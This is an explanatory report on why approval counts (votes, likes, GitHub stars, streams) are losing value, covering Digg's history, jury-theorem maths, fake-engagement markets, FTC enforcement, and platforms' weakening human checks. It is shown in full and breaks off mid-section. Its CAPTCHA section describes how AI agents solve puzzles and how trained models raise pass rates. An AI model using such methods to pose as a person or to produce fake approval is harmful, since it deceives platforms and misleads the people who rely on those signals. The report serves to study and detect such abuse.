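# From Approval Counts to Trusted Endorsement When Platforms Cannot Verify Humans

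## What approval counts are and why people relied on them

Websites collect approval from users through likes, upvotes, stars, follows, streams and ratings, usually with a single click, and display the totals. For about twenty years, people have used these totals as a rough guide to what is worth reading, buying or listening to, and websites have used them to decide what to show first. The news site Digg did much to spread this practice. In 2026 it shut down temporarily, partly because the people running it no longer trusted its counts.

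### Digg, 2004 to 2026

Kevin Rose and three collaborators started Digg in late 2004. Editors chose the stories on most news sites, but Digg let its users choose. Anyone could submit a link, and other users could "digg" it (vote it up) or "bury" it (vote it down). A new story went into a queue, and if it gathered enough diggs, the site's software moved it to the front page. The front page mattered because most visitors read nothing else, according to an early study, *Social Networks and Social Information Filtering on Digg*.

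For *Analysis of Social Voting Patterns on Digg*, Lerman and Galstyan (2008) collected about 200 recently promoted stories from the technology section on 30 June 2006, when users were submitting one or two new stories every minute. No front-page story in the data had fewer than 43 votes, and no story still in the queue had more than 42. Outsiders could therefore easily see the threshold, although the software also took account of how fast the votes arrived. Digg kept the exact formula secret and changed it regularly so that promoters of bogus stories would not know what to aim at.

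Some users still learned to manipulate the system. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked users, 3% had submitted 35% of the group's front-page stories. In September 2006, after a dispute over the dominance of these top users, Digg changed its software to favour stories with a more diverse set of voters. Such changes were unpopular, and after one of them Rose and the chief executive, Jay Adelson, phoned in to a podcast at eleven at night to defend it, according to Search Engine Land's *Digg Updates Algorithm*. By 2010 people were buying and selling votes. In *Digg's v4 launch*, a former Digg engineer recalls voting rings that evaded the company's algorithms, sold access to the front page and threatened the lives of staff who tried to stop them.

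At its height Digg drew around 40 million visitors a month. Then a redesign in August 2010 went badly, many users left for the rival site Reddit, and in 2012 the owners sold the company in parts. Editors ran what was left for more than a decade. Digg's main invention was its approval button. Publishers as large as the *New York Times* had put a "Digg This" button on their pages, and Gizmodo's *Remember Digg?* treats the "like" as the button's direct descendant.

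In March 2025 Rose bought Digg back with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, and Justin Mezzell became chief executive. They knew bots (accounts run by software) would be a problem. When the new site opened to the public on 14 January 2026, they planned to combine several kinds of evidence that an account belonged to a genuine participant. Some communities might ask members to prove they owned the product under discussion, according to 9to5Mac's *Digg and Reddit creators relaunch Digg to compete with Reddit*.

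On 13 March, after two months, Mezzell announced that the site was closing, in a letter that 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes at length. Spammers trying to push pages up in search results had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, and they arrived within hours of the opening. The team banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but this was not enough. Mezzell wrote that a site without votes and comments it could trust had "lost the foundation a community platform is built on".

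Bots were only part of the failure Mezzell was explaining. Singh (2026), in *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*, reported for Reuters that the company had also failed to win enough users from established platforms. According to a passage of the letter that Chris Messina quoted on the product-launch site Product Hunt, the team had underestimated people's loyalty to their existing communities. So it is hard to know how much fake votes contributed to the closure. Still, it is significant that the people who could see the votes best stopped trusting them.

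Digg came back on 11 May with Rose as chief executive and without reader votes. The new site followed about 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media. Digg chose them by looking at who follows whom on X (formerly Twitter), and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, topped the list, as Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reported. The site gathered the stories that people on X were discussing and showed the profile pictures of those posting about each one. Rose did not explain how this would keep bots out, but removing votes was part of the answer, because a spammer with ten thousand new accounts had no way to vote. Rose promised to add other subjects after AI but gave no date.

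### Terms, and who uses the numbers

A digg, a like, a five-star rating and a stream of a song are all *approval signals*, single acts by which an account marks something as good or worth attention. An *approval count* is the total or average of such signals, with every account weighted the same. Digg's 43 votes were an approval count, as is the 4.6 rating beside a product on a shopping site. An *endorsement* is an approval signal whose weight depends on who gives it or what they give up to do so. When Digg dropped its vote button and began to follow a chosen list of people, it moved from approval counts to endorsements.

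*Fake approval* is an approval signal that somebody bought, exchanged or automated and that reflects nobody's opinion of the thing approved. *Sybil accounts* are multiple accounts that one party controls and presents as separate people. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Fake approval and Sybil accounts often occur together, but either can occur alone. A person who is paid a dollar to like a video they have never watched produces fake approval from a real account. If a fan votes for a song from five accounts, the opinion is sincere but is counted five times.

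Approval counts have three kinds of reader, and the obvious one is people. A visitor who sees 2,000 upvotes on an article spends ten minutes on it because they assume many others looked at it and thought it was good.

Ranking software is the second, and it often matters more, because it decides what people see in the first place. Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, is a good example because Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, worked out its method by tracking the top 60 stories for several days. Leaving penalties aside, the formula was

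$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{votes}-1)^{0.8}}{(\text{age in hours}+2)^{1.8}}$$

The exponent on age is larger than the exponent on votes, so every story eventually sinks. Early votes also have a large effect. A one-hour-old story with 20 votes has the same score as a ten-hour-old story with about 430, so anyone who can arrange a couple of dozen votes in the first hour can get a good deal of attention. Even then, Hacker News did not rely on votes alone. Shirriff found that 20% of front-page stories carried some penalty, and that a "controversial" story dropped sharply after its fortieth comment.

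AI systems are the newest users of approval counts. An assistant that recommends a restaurant, or a software agent that picks a free code library to install, sees the same ratings and stars that a person would and may take them as evidence. The May 2026 version of Digg worked partly this way. Its software pulled posts from X and analysed each story's popularity and the sentiment about it to choose what to show.

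### Why a count can inform

The classic argument for trusting a count of votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to a group that must choose between two options, one of which is right, when each member votes independently and has the same probability $p$ of choosing correctly. If $p$ is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

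Take voters who are right 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin. With $n$ voters, $n$ being odd, the chance that the majority is right is the chance that more than half of them are:

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.55^{k}\, 0.45^{\,n-k}$$

This comes to about 63% for 11 voters, 84% for 101, and 99.9% for 1,001. The majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, even though each voter is no more accurate, because individual mistakes largely cancel while the slight lean towards the right answer adds up. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time.

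The margin of a finished vote gives a better estimate than this average. For a known $p$, and $q = 1 - p$, the probability that the majority is right after a win by $d$ votes is $1/(1 + (q/p)^d)$, a result that *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies to people who consult several AI systems at once. The total number of votes doesn't affect this probability. If each voter is right 55% of the time, splits of 30 to 10 and 510 to 490 both have a margin of 20, and both give about 98% confidence. A split of 51 to 50 gives 55%, no better than asking one person. In the paper's example, 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the split is 8 to 6.

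The theorem assumes that voters are equally competent, are each more likely to be right than wrong, act independently, and each pick exactly one of two options (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). A like button breaks the last assumption, since most people who see a post press nothing. For approval counts, the two most important conditions are that the voters are separate and their votes are sincere.

Errors cancel only when the accounts vote separately. If one person controls all 101 accounts and votes the same way from each, the majority is right 55% of the time, just as often as that person is. Accounts can also make the same errors without any fraud. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test of nine AI models as a panel of judges. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did not meaningfully beat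 its best single member. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights. Human voters are presumably more varied than nine language models, but the finding is directly relevant to accounts run by software. A thousand agents built on two or three models might all vote in good faith and still add only a handful of independent judgements.

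Complete independence is also hard to combine with good judgement, even among people. In their working paper *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. People become better judges by reading the same reviews and talking to one another, but these habits also make their mistakes more alike.

Sincerity matters because the 55% figure assumes each voter looked at the options and reported their own opinion. A paid vote goes to whoever paid for it, regardless of which option is better. Among 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the better option wins by about ten votes on average, so eleven fake approvals for the worse option are enough to overturn a typical result.

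### Why a signal needs a cost

The margin formula also shows that each extra vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by $p/q$, which is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, for the voters above. The ratio is above 1 only because the better option is more likely than the worse one to attract a vote. In general, a signal is informative only if it is harder to send falsely than truly. If anyone who wants to promote something can produce votes at will, and promoters of bad things want to as often as promoters of good ones, then a vote is equally likely in either case. The ratio is then 1, and even a thousand extra votes leave the odds unchanged.

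Faking approval can be harder than giving it honestly because it takes more money or time, or risks a ban or a damaged reputation. A click alone takes the same effort whether or not the person means it. The work around the click protected early vote counts. An honest reader had already opened the article and had an account, so voting took almost no extra effort. A promoter who wanted 43 votes on Digg needed 43 accounts that looked like different people, or 43 friends willing to help, and had to find another for every further vote. That was never much of a barrier, and Digg's voting rings got over it once a place on the front page was valuable enough, but it did hold back people with less to gain.

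Software that can open accounts and use them much as a person would removes most of that work. Mezzell's letter is consistent with this. He wrote that the team had expected bots but had misjudged their scale, their sophistication and how quickly they would find the site.

### What honest counts got wrong

Even without cheating, approval counts were an imperfect guide. Early votes influence later ones, most directly by affecting who sees an item. On Digg in 2006, a story collected votes slowly while it was in the queue and much faster once it reached the front page. All the front-page stories in Lerman and Galstyan's sample were promoted on the basis of their first few dozen votes, but a fifth ended with more than 1,500 votes and another fifth with fewer than about 500. Laboratory experiments on herding have also found that people tend to favour what others have already chosen.

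Digg further distorted its vote counts by letting users follow others, called friends, and see what they had voted for. Lerman and Galstyan counted how many of a story's first votes came from followers of people who had already voted for it. For 30% of the stories, at least half of the first ten votes came from such followers. The larger their share of the early votes, the lower the story's final total, and this pattern was visible within the first six to ten votes. One little-known user's story reached the front page after Rose, who had the most followers on the site, voted for it early, but it finished with 185 votes.

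Part of this pattern probably comes from the sample, which included only stories that had reached the front page. A story that got there with the help of friends had shown less appeal to strangers than one that got there without them. Still, ten votes from unconnected people were better evidence of a story's appeal than ten votes from one circle of friends, and Digg's front-page total did not distinguish between the two.

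A deeper difficulty is that popularity and quality are different things. Lerman and Galstyan call a story "interesting" if it ended with at least 520 votes, so their study shows that early votes can predict later votes, not whether the stories were accurate or worth anyone's time. Jury theorems have the same gap. In their book chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind all such theorems is that one alternative is objectively correct. This assumption is reasonable for some approval counts, such as those for a phone charger, which either works or doesn't, as buyers can find out. It is doubtful that there is a right answer about a song or a joke. A news story falls somewhere in between, since its accuracy is a matter of fact but few voters are in a position to check it.

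## How fake approval is produced and what it costs

Websites now sell ready-made accounts and the likes, followers and stars that come from them, and many list their prices openly. Most platforms ask a new user to confirm a phone number. In 2006, a story needed 43 votes to reach Digg's front page. Buying phone confirmations for 43 accounts, one per vote, cost about $11 at the average US price between July 2024 and July 2025.

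### Where fake approval comes from

Throwaway accounts are the cheapest source of fake approval. Software or a low-paid worker registers an account, uses it for a like or two and abandons it. Platforms catch many of these accounts because they have no history, so suppliers also sell aged accounts, which are months or years old and have enough activity to look ordinary. Buyers pay more for accounts that last. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl et al., 2025) cites a 2023 report on the sale of stars on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers publish their code. A star, GitHub's version of a like, cost €0.08 from an automatically created account, but GitHub detected such accounts and removed them and their stars within a month. A "quality" star, from an account less prone to detection, cost €0.80.

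Real people supply fake approval too. Some are paid for each like or follow they complete from a task list. Others join exchange groups, whose members agree to like or star one another's work. Companies sometimes offer gifts for approval. The makers of the database OceanBase gave gifts to people who starred it on GitHub, and their chief technology officer apologised in 2021. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) count stars from all these sources as fake, because such stars are not evidence that anyone uses or values the software.

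An autoliker uses its customers' accounts to like one another's posts. Each customer gives the service a password or an access token (a key that lets software act for the account) and receives likes from other customers' accounts in return. These accounts belong to real people with real friends and histories, and the owners may not know what their accounts have liked. A platform that could confirm that every account belonged to a separate living person would stop throwaway accounts, but piecework, exchange groups and autolikers could continue.

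### What an account costs

To confirm a new user's phone number, a platform texts a code to it, and the user types the code in. Suppliers keep thousands of SIM cards to receive these codes and sell the codes one at a time. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

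The price of verifying a fake account differs mostly by country. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia in the year to July 2025. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. Averaged across countries, a verification cost $0.10 on X and Instagram, $0.11 on TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.12 on Amazon, $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp.

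These are list prices, and some of the codes don't work. The Cambridge team's attempts to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the gap came from the kind of phone number each supplier provided. Many platforms now refuse numbers that business telephone services issue in bulk, but they struggle to tell a supplier's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. A buyer who also had to pay for the failures would spend nearly five times the list price with the worse supplier, though a US account would still cost little more than a dollar.

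Prices also respond to demand, which suggests that people are buying. The team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Both apps show the user's phone number, so a campaign aimed at one country needs accounts from that country. Prices for Facebook and Instagram, where an account from any country works, showed no link with elections.

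### Test purchases and what the platforms removed

Accounts are only one input to fake approval. To find out what the approval itself costs and how long it lasts, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, buys some almost every year. In the latest round, between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and ordered engagement for them from ten suppliers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and identified 30,011 separate accounts as the source.

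The team reports spending €252 on these purchases, but gives the same total for a separate test on advertisements, so the average price of a like is uncertain. Some individual prices are clearer, such as €10 for 156,000 views on X. Together, 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers cost most on X and least on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X. Prices on the other platforms had moved closer together since 2024.

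The researchers then checked the purchased engagement for four weeks, and the accounts behind it after five weeks, to see what the platforms did. The table also gives the average price of a ready-made account in 2025, which they took from three online markets.

| Platform | Price of a ready-made account, 2025 (euro cents) | Accounts removed after five weeks | Purchased engagement still showing after four weeks |
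|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte (Russian) | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |

(Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok's remaining engagement in different places.)

An Instagram account can sell for under a cent, even though verifying one costs ten cents by the Cambridge figure. The most likely explanation is that the Cambridge figure averages prices across all countries, while account sellers can register wherever codes are cheapest and sell used accounts.

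On average, platforms removed half of the fake accounts within five weeks, compared with 13% in 2024. But removing an account often leaves its approval in place. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts but still displayed 70% of what they had delivered, and Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts without removing a single like or comment.

At these prices, removing fake likes also does little to deter buyers. If 43% of an order survives on X, a buyer who wants 1,000 likes to last a month must order about 2,300. On sites such as Hacker News, where early votes decide what people see, a like that disappears after a week has already had its effect. Delays hurt buyers there more, and platforms made some progress in slowing delivery. Suppliers delivered about 76.5% of orders within 72 hours in 2025, down from 96% the year before.

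User reports had little effect. The team reported a sample of the fake accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the findings. It removed the fake activity from the posts the researchers showed it but left similar activity on the others.

The suppliers take payment in cryptocurrency. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace ten of the payments and managed to follow four to a supplier's own address. The address that had received the most money, about $265,000 in 681 payments between September 2023 and October 2025, probably belonged to a Russian operator. Another had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments, or roughly $95 each. These amounts suggest small businesses with regular customers, but they are minimum figures for each business because suppliers can use many addresses.

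Language models change this trade mainly through comments, because likes contain no text. Older fake accounts mostly posted on their own pages and boosted one another. Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, examined newer ones for the NATO centre's study and found them replying to journalists' and influencers' posts with text that matched the topic and tone. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing the event as fake. That figure depends on the company's own models and its analysts' review, and such judgements become harder to check as fake accounts become more convincing.

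### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub publishes a record of nearly everything its accounts do, so outsiders can search the whole site for fake approval instead of testing a few posts. Each project, called a repository, displays the number of stars that accounts have given it. Programmers use this number when they choose software to build on, and some investors use it when they judge start-ups. In a paper that appeared at a leading software engineering conference in April 2026, He and colleagues searched all 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Their tool, StarScout, looks for two patterns.

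The *low-activity signature* picks out throwaway accounts. An account fits it if it starred a single repository, took at most one other action there on the same day, and did nothing else. An honest newcomer can do the same, so the researchers counted these stars only in repositories with at least 50 suspected fake stars. They chose 50 because merchants often set that as their minimum order.

The *lockstep signature* picks out accounts that a merchant uses again and again. The merchant has promised to deliver each order within a certain time, so the same group of accounts tends to star the same repositories at about the same times. A group of accounts $U$ and a group of repositories $R$ are in lockstep if

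$$|U| \ge n, \quad |R| \ge m, \quad \text{and for every } r \in R: \; \big|\{u \in U : u \text{ starred } r \text{ between } t_r \text{ and } t_r + \Delta t\}\big| \ge \rho n$$

where $t_r$ is a starting time that can differ from one repository to the next. The researchers required at least 50 accounts ($n$) and 10 repositories ($m$). Each repository had to get at least 25 stars from the group ($\rho n$, with $\rho$ at one half) within some 30-day period ($\Delta t$). An exhaustive search for such groups would take far too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook had deployed against fake likes. CopyCatch starts from one repository and enlarges the group step by step, which means it can miss some.

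The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million of them through lockstep. Some of those repositories had probably done nothing wrong. Many very popular projects had a small proportion of fake stars, and the researchers infer that fake accounts star well-known projects to look normal. They therefore kept only repositories where fake stars made up more than 10% of all stars ever received and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 repositories with what the researchers call fake star campaigns, involving about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The other suspected fake stars, more than two million, were not part of any identified campaign.

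Security researchers had already documented a network of 847 malicious repositories that used suspicious accounts to gather stars. StarScout found 688 of them (81%) and 76% of the 15,672 accounts involved. This supports its results and shows how much it misses, at least for one kind of campaign.

It is harder to know how many repositories and accounts the tool flags wrongly, since nobody outside the trade can prove that a particular star is fake. He and colleagues instead checked what had since disappeared from GitHub. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with campaigns and 57% of a sample of the accounts were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of ordinary repositories and 4% of a random sample of ordinary stargazers. This is strong evidence that something was wrong with the flagged repositories, although GitHub may have deleted many of them for malware, regardless of their stars.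 The evidence about individual accounts is weaker. About 15% of the accounts in campaigns also wrote code and created repositories, and when the researchers checked some of these by hand, they could not always tell whether a real person was behind them. They note that even a tool that was 99% precise would have wrongly flagged about 180 repositories, and they avoid naming any that are not obviously malicious.

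Campaign stars make up only about 1.2% of all stars in the period, but they had a much larger effect on the middle of the rankings. In July 2024, the worst month, 3,499 of the repositories that received 50 or more stars had campaigns, or 16.66% of that group. A repository could enter the group by buying a few dozen stars. Merchants then charged between $0.10 and about $2 a star, with the cheapest order of 50 at about $6, and promised delivery within minutes to a month. GitHub's list of trending projects was less affected. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with campaigns appeared on it in the archive the researchers used, which covers just five programming languages.

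Most campaigns promoted software that would harm whoever installed it. The deleted repositories often had names offering pirated programs, game cheats or cryptocurrency trading bots, and the team conclude that most were probably malicious. One repository with 111 stars, at least 109 of them apparently fake, claimed to be a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. In a random sample of the repositories still online, 31% were spam or phishing. Many of the others were AI projects, which also made up about a third of the campaign repositories that reached the trending list.

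To test whether fake stars bring in real users, a study by He and colleagues compared each repository's monthly gains in fake and real stars with the real stars it gained later. The model controlled for fixed differences between repositories and for general changes over time. A 1% rise in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more, about a fifth as much, and with 0.03% more the month after that. From then on, repositories with 1% more accumulated fake stars gained about 0.04% fewer real ones.

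The study advises developers against buying stars for this reason, but the result is a correlation. Developers who buy stars may also be inexperienced or impatient, and their projects might have faded anyway. Buying stars for randomly chosen repositories would be a better test, but the researchers declined to buy any, even to check their tool, because the money would go to the merchants. The later penalty also matters only to developers who plan to keep their projects going. Of the repositories with campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days, which is long enough to infect someone who trusted the star count.

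### Streams that pay

On a music service, fake approval can earn money directly. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that streaming platforms pay royalties out of a limited pool of revenue, so each fraudulent payment leaves less for other musicians. Someone who uploads a song and has software play it all day takes money from the pool without persuading any listener.

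AI music generators have made the songs nearly free to produce as well. Since January 2025, the streaming service Deezer has used a tool that detects fully AI-generated tracks from traces the generators leave in the sound. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that such tracks made up about 39% of daily uploads in January 2026, 44% in April and more than half on peak days in June, when about 90,000 arrived each day. They account for only 1% to 3% of plays, partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations. Deezer (2026) reported that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, depending on the month, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue.

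If AI tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they produced about 2.6% of all streams fraudulently, which is at most a third of the fraud that Deezer detected. Most fraudulent plays therefore went to other music. The figures cover only what Deezer's own detectors caught, and the company now sells its AI-detection tool to others. Even so, the fraud rate for AI tracks was ten times the rate for the whole catalogue, which is hard to explain unless many uploaders never expected an audience.

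Deezer removes the fraudulent plays it finds before it calculates royalties. In July 2026 it also said it would take down AI tracks that people had used for streaming fraud and AI tracks that nobody had played for six months. A music service has a strong reason to do this because fake plays cost its paying partners money, while a social network has no such direct loss when it displays a fake like.

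### Comments to a public body

Public agencies also treat the volume of comments as a measure of opinion, even though they rarely hold a public vote. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution across much of the Los Angeles region, considered rules that would have added fees to gas-powered water heaters and furnaces, starting at $50 for a heater and $100 for a furnace. The agency usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails against this proposal. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

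A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, published in Government Technology in 2026 as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C. that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. A public affairs consultant had used the platform to organise the opposition, and did not say who paid. The agency's security staff had been suspicious and wrote to a small sample of the people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

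Three people out of five suggests that some comments were sent without the consent of the people named, but five answers are too few to estimate how common this was among 20,000. It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region to produce the messages, and the company denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. If that is right, many of the emails came from real people who agreed with the text and did little more than click.

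The effect on the vote is uncertain too. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced it, but about 250 people also joined the meeting, many worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any such rules in court. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general to investigate this campaign and a similar one, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules.

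Whatever happened in this case, the software weakens a check that officials used to rely on. A form-letter campaign produces thousands of copies of the same text, and a reader can see at once that one organisation wrote it. CiviClick's website offers AI help in writing custom letters instead, and 20,000 differently worded emails look much more like messages that 20,000 people wrote independently.

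### What the law reaches

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a rule on fake reviews and fake popularity in August 2024. One section, *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, bans selling or buying indicators that a person "knew or should have known to be fake". The ban applies to sellers if customers could use the fakes to materially misrepresent their influence or importance for a commercial purpose, and to buyers if the fakes actually misrepresent the buyer's. The indicators include followers, subscribers, views, plays, likes, shares and comments, according to the law firm BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators*. Other sections prohibit fake reviews, paying for reviews that must be positive, and suppressing bad ones. The FTC says advertising agencies and review brokers can be liable as well as the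 business that benefits.

A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation of the FTC's Consumer Review Rule. Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* reports that the FTC included this figure in the ten warning letters it sent to companies in December 2025. For a company that can be identified and made to pay, a ten-cent like is a bad bargain if anyone finds out.

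Two cases in 2026 show how the agency has used the rule. In April it brought allegations against TruHeight, which sold supplements that were supposed to make children taller. The company's website carried several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees, and the company allegedly bought more than 150 fake social media profiles, according to the watchdog group Truth in Advertising. The FTC says a vendor created the profiles to post fake reviews automatically. TruHeight agreed to a $4 million judgment but could not afford most of it, and the final order requires the company and its two principals to pay $750,000. In May the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as a series of local repair firms, employed no technicians, and wrote or bought its own five-star reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer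 Reviews Rule* takes the two cases as a sign that enforcement is increasing.

Both defendants used fake reviews to sell their own goods or services to American consumers. Neither was in the business of selling likes or followers. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing service included a feature for generating consumer reviews. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled that settlement on its own initiative, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare.

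Much of the fake approval in this market is either not covered by the rule or hard to police under it. A teenager who buys followers to impress friends has no commercial purpose. A comment to an air-quality regulator is neither a consumer review nor a measure of social media influence. A start-up that buys GitHub stars to attract investors has a commercial purpose, but a court would have to decide whether stars measure "social media influence". People who use stars to spread malware are already committing worse offences. Many sellers also operate from countries with little legal oversight and take payment through channels that Latvia's investigators could follow less than half the time.

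Some governments have targeted the phone numbers instead. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that receive verification codes. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of other people, and by September 2025 suppliers had stopped offering Russian numbers, though those based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

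## Why platforms can no longer tell who is a person

Most platforms send new users a text-message code to keep out software and duplicate accounts. Platforms also set puzzles, record how visitors click, analyse what they write, film their faces and inspect their identity documents. Each check relies on something that used to indicate a person, such as being able to read distorted letters or owning a phone. Software can now do some of these things, and suppliers sell the rest. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that some systems depend on the assumption that a human is on the other side, and that this assumption is becoming less reliable.

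An approval count needs separate people and sincere votes, but most checks show only that a person was present, usually at one moment.

### Puzzles

A CAPTCHA is a small task meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as typing warped text, clicking the right pictures or dragging a slider into place. Passing it proves that whatever was operating the browser could do the task, which was good evidence of a person while software couldn't do it.

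The evidence on whether CAPTCHAs can tell people from AI has changed quickly. *Open CaptchaWorld*, published in May 2025, tested people and AI models on 20 kinds of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3%, and every model fell far short. Nine months later, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed a picture-choosing puzzle every time, and that leading models passed 80% to 90% of attempts at "Bingo", in which the solver swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row. To solve Bingo, an agent takes a screenshot, turns the grid into a table, looks for a swap that works and clicks twice. It can check each step before the next, so mistakes seldom build up.

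Liu and colleagues then designed 27 kinds of puzzle around tasks agents do badly, such as piecing together evidence that appears only over several steps. People still solved nearly all of them, while strong models passed fewer than one in ten. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, object that several of these puzzles use animation or timed clicks, which an agent working from screenshots cannot see. The low scores may therefore reflect the agents' tools more than their abilities, and better tools could raise them.

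Ding and colleagues' own 125 puzzles have no time limit and show every clue on screen. In one, the player has to get a sofa round the corner of a corridor. In November 2026 people solved 94.1% of the puzzles, taking 33 seconds on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, and the best model with freely downloadable weights, Kimi K3, solved 32%. The gap is real but gives a website little protection. If a site allows three tries at randomly chosen puzzles, an agent that passes 74.1% of them gets through 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues regard even a 50% pass rate as a critical failure and want the figure close to zero.

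New kinds of puzzle also become less effective with use. A site has to generate a fresh puzzle for each visitor, or people would share the answers, and the same program can also generate training data. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 worked solutions from their own generator, and its pass rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. It also got better at other CAPTCHA tests. An attacker would not have a site's generator but could write an imitation.

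### Behaviour, phone numbers and writing

A platform can also look at how a visitor solves the puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. When only the answer counted, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 90%. For eight of the kinds, *HLL* also checked whether the record of clicks and drags fitted a genuine attempt. With that check, Opus fell from 88% to 24% on those eight, and the highest score was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 45%. Models often reached the right answer without the steps that should have led to it.

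That comparison overstates how much stronger a test behaviour is than the puzzle itself, because it used general-purpose models that nobody had trained to move a mouse like a person. Those models were also already behind the best ones by the end of 2026. Behaviour checks on voting have a different weakness, because people paid to like a video click just as anyone else does.

A phone code proves that somebody had access to a number when the text arrived. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study of the market in these codes, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). His colleague Anton Dek told the University of Cambridge that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. In October 2025, authorities in Austria, Estonia, Finland and Latvia, working with Europol, the EU's police agency, broke up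 a single supplier. Europol believes that people used the supplier's numbers to open more than 49 million accounts, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*.

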